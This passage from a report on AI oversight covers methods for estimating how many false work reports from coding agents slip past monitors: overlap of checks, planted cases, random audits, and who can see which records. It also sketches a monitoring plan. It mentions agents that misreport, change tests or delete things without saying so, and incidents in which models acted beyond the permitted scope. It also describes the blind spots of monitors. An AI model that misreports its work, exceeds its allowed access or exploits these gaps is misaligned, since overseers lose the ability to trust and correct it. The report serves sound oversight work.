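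| Found by both | Found in total | Estimated total | Estimated missed | Actually missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| 60 | 160 | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| 90 | 130 | 133 | 3 | 70 |
| 100 | 120 | 120 | 0 | 80 |

Greater overlap between two checks makes their findings look more complete. With 90 misreports in common, the estimated total is 133, and an overseer would conclude that the checks had missed only three when they had missed 70.

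The estimate can still be useful as a minimum. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) proves that it can't exceed the true number of misses if one check finding a fault never makes the other less likely to find it. In the paper's example, three AI reviewers screen 1,000 papers, and experts accept 120 of those they recommend. So few of the 120 were recommended by more than one reviewer that the reviewers must have missed at least 150 other acceptable papers. Checks that specialise in different faults can break the proof's condition, and then the estimate may be far too high, as in the first row of the table.

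We can test the formula on Dong's data tables because the total number of faulty tables is known. The two checks flagged 92 and 65 faulty tables, with 45 in common, so the formula gives a total of about 133. The true total was 140, so the checks missed 28 tables, compared with the estimated 21.

The method also needs both checks to find a reasonable number of the same cases. *Context Engineering* (2026) describes two reviews of the same work, one of which found no defects and the other 12. With no overlap, the ordinary formula would divide by zero, and an adjusted version gives a total of 12. This total doesn't show that the second review found everything, because a review that finds nothing can't show what another one missed. Overseers should confirm each case before counting it, because false alarms that only one check raises would inflate the estimate.

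### Fishing boats missing from both records

Kroodsma and colleagues faced this problem when they counted the tuna-fishing fleet. AIS placed ships inside their radar images 529 times, counting a ship once for each image it was in. Radar made 493 detections, and 391 of them matched AIS. From these figures, the simple formula estimates a total of 667. At least one of the two records included 631 of these, so both would have missed 36.

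That figure is probably too low, because larger ships are both more likely to carry AIS and easier for radar to detect. In these images, radar detected more than 90% of 60-metre ships but only about 20% of 20-metre ships.

The researchers therefore worked from the lengths of the 102 ships that radar detected without a matching broadcast. They used the broadcasting ships to estimate how often radar detects a ship of each length and how far off its length measurements are. They then calculated which mix of silent ships would most likely have produced those 102 detections. They estimated 172 silent ships in the Indian Ocean area, give or take 30, and 19 in the Pacific area, give or take three. Of these 191 ships, about 89 appeared in neither record, two and a half times the simple formula's estimate.

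Fishing registries provide a rough check on this. Boats from Taiwan and the Seychelles accounted for about 90% of the fishing in the Indian Ocean area, and 38–39% of their registered boats did not appear in AIS. The radar method estimated that 32–40% of fishing boats there were silent. The similar figures give the radar estimate some support, although some of the registered boats may have been fishing elsewhere or not at all.

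To test the method, Kroodsma and colleagues fitted it to some of the broadcasting ships and used it to predict how many others there were from radar alone. The average error was 9%, but they could test the method only on ships that broadcast. If silent ships are more often made of materials that reflect radar poorly, the estimate is too low.

### Planted cases

An overseer can also measure misses by planting false reports, much as OverclaimBench plants defects. This avoids the problem of correlated checks because the overseer knows exactly how many false reports were planted.

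However, the detection rate for planted misreports applies to real ones only if both are equally hard to catch. Suppose a check catches 90 of 100 planted misreports and has found 120 real ones. A 90% detection rate implies about 133 real misreports in total. If the real ones are subtler and the check catches only 60% of them, the total is 200. Planted cases that are too easy therefore make the estimate of missed misreports too low, as do checks that tend to miss the same cases.

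Other research that Dong cites gives some reason to worry about this. In one study, models almost always detected flaws that researchers had planted in statistical work, but in another, no model found more than 21.1% of serious errors in real scientific manuscripts. The tasks and models also differed, so the difference between planted and real errors may explain only part of the gap.

Cases meant to be honest need checking too. In Dong's study of reported results, the model flagged 12 of 74 reports that were supposed to be free of faults. Eight of the flags were correct, because Dong had accidentally introduced defects while preparing the reports. Counting all 12 as false alarms would have tripled the model's apparent error rate.

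Known incidents can also serve as test cases. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but left out some transcripts in which models had internet access. After finding a fourth incident among these, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The scan found all four known incidents again and no others as serious.

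This is reassuring but not conclusive. A scan that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four one time in 16. Anthropic had also studied these incidents before it built the scan, and new incidents may look different. Anthropic had not anticipated the behaviour in its pre-release tests, none of which included a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and could not be solved within the permitted scope.

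### Sampling the reports that raised no alarm

The most direct way to estimate misses is to thoroughly review a random sample of the reports that no check flagged. Chang and Zhang show that only such a sample can establish the number of misses without assumptions about how the checks behave.

*TensorBound* (2026), a study of faults in the software that runs AI models, estimated how many relevant faults its first filter of bug reports had missed. Two people reviewed a sample of 600 excluded reports and found four relevant faults. That implies about 45 among all the excluded reports, with a 95% interval of 14 to 111. The filter had therefore kept between 70% and 95% of the relevant faults. The range is wide because it is based on only four faults.

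Finding rare misses requires large samples. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that if a quarter of all items would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. In the example at the start of this section, the independent checks leave 40 misreports among roughly 9,800 unflagged reports. An overseer would have to review about 1,100 of those reports at random to have the same chance of finding at least one misreport.

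A sample also can't reveal anything outside the records it comes from. Global Fishing Watch cites estimates of more than two million small fishing boats working close to shore, most of which current monitoring can't detect. Even careful sampling of large ships' tracks provides no information about these boats.

### Who holds the records

Overseers can combine only the records they can get. Welch and colleagues point out that when a coastal state spots an unidentified foreign boat on radar, it often can't look up the boat's VMS track, because national governments restrict access to the data.

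For AI agents built on proprietary models, the model's developer holds the activations and the full reasoning traces. Everyone else depends on what the developer chooses or is legally required to share.

| Party | Records it can usually get | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| User | The work report, the changed files, often the tool log, and at best a summary of the trace | Whether the agent did the work and the tests pass |
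| Outside evaluator | Full traces and access to models, if the developer agrees | Whether the developer's test results hold up, and whether traces contradict reports in the runs it sees |
| Regulator | The developer's published documents and required reports | Whether the developer's statements are complete and agree with one another |
| Developer | All of these, plus activations | Any of the above, and what the model represented internally, as far as probes can show it |

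Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each give only partial information about outside access to traces and model design. Full traces help competitors and may reveal dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. But without them, outsiders can't reproduce the scores developers publish about their own monitoring. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving access to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and governments, instead of to everyone.

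There is some precedent for this. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including full traces. They also shared unpublished information about how they monitored AI use inside their own companies. Apollo Research (2026) notes that such access is still voluntary. Google DeepMind says only that it may share full traces when doing so is proportionate to a particular purpose.

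After its security incidents, Anthropic agreed to let METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. This helped even before METR had reached any conclusions, because while assembling material for METR, Anthropic found the transcripts its first search had missed. Those transcripts led it to the fourth incident. Anthropic has also published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check its account of that case.

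Regulators mostly have to rely on what developers report. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) says that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. The paper discusses California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as legal frameworks relevant to such use. A regulator can compare one company document with another, but it would need the logs to find out whether an agent's report from the period of internal use was true.

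### A plan for overseeing a coding agent

Suppose a company uses coding agents for 10,000 jobs a month. It stores the tool logs on a machine the agents can't reach, but it can't see the full reasoning traces. A reasonable plan might look like this.

| Check | Jobs it covers |
|---|---|
| Software compares a standard report form with the tool log and reruns the tests on a clean copy | All |
| A model from another developer compares the rest of the report with the log | All |
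| A person reviews the whole job | Every job that either check flags, plus a random sample of the others |
| The agent reports on a job whose outcome the company already knows | About 100 extra jobs a month |

Events such as a gap in the log, an unreported deletion or a change to the tests should lead to a full review even if the report looks accurate. Attempts to reach a forbidden system must be stopped before any review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks such an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Other monitors scan the transcripts later.

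In a full review, a person reads the log and inspects the finished work. If the report is false, the reviewer can restrict the agent's permissions while testing for intent by rerunning the last step with and without a warning that the reviewer will read the log.

We can estimate the review time for the same 200 misreports and 9,800 honest reports by assuming that the software catches 60% of the misreports and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest reports, while the model catches 50% and wrongly flags 2%. We also assume that all their errors are independent and that each review takes 20 minutes.

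| Rule for starting a review | Misreports caught | False alarms | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software flags the report | 120 | 49 | 56 hours |
| Either check flags it | 160 | 244 | 135 hours |
| Both checks flag it | 60 | 1 | 20 hours |

With the model added, the company catches 40 more misreports and spends 78 more hours on review, or about two hours for each one. That is probably worth it if a false report could put broken code into a payment system, but perhaps not for a draft that somebody will rewrite anyway. If the model catches only misreports that the software has already caught, the company spends about 65 extra hours on false alarms and finds nothing new. So it should record which check flagged each confirmed case and drop any check that rarely finds something the others miss.

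Too many false alarms can also make a check unusable. Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous cyber activity would have blocked the three incidents it tested them on, but the company doesn't use them in security exercises because they flag so much.

Reviewing the random sample takes longer than reviewing the alarms. Reviewing 600 unflagged jobs takes 200 hours, so the company might review 200 a month and combine three months' results, as long as the agents and checks stay the same. It could also sample risky jobs more heavily. If it reviews half of the jobs involving payments and one in 20 of the rest, each misreport it finds counts as two in the first group and 20 in the second.

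Suppose the company reviews 600 of a month's unflagged jobs, chosen with equal probability, and finds two misreports. That suggests about 32 misreports among all the unflagged jobs that month, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 115. In its summary for the month, the company should give that range alongside the 160 misreports its checks caught. It should also explain that neither figure includes misreports that reviewers can't recognise even in a full review, such as a false claim to have read a file carefully.
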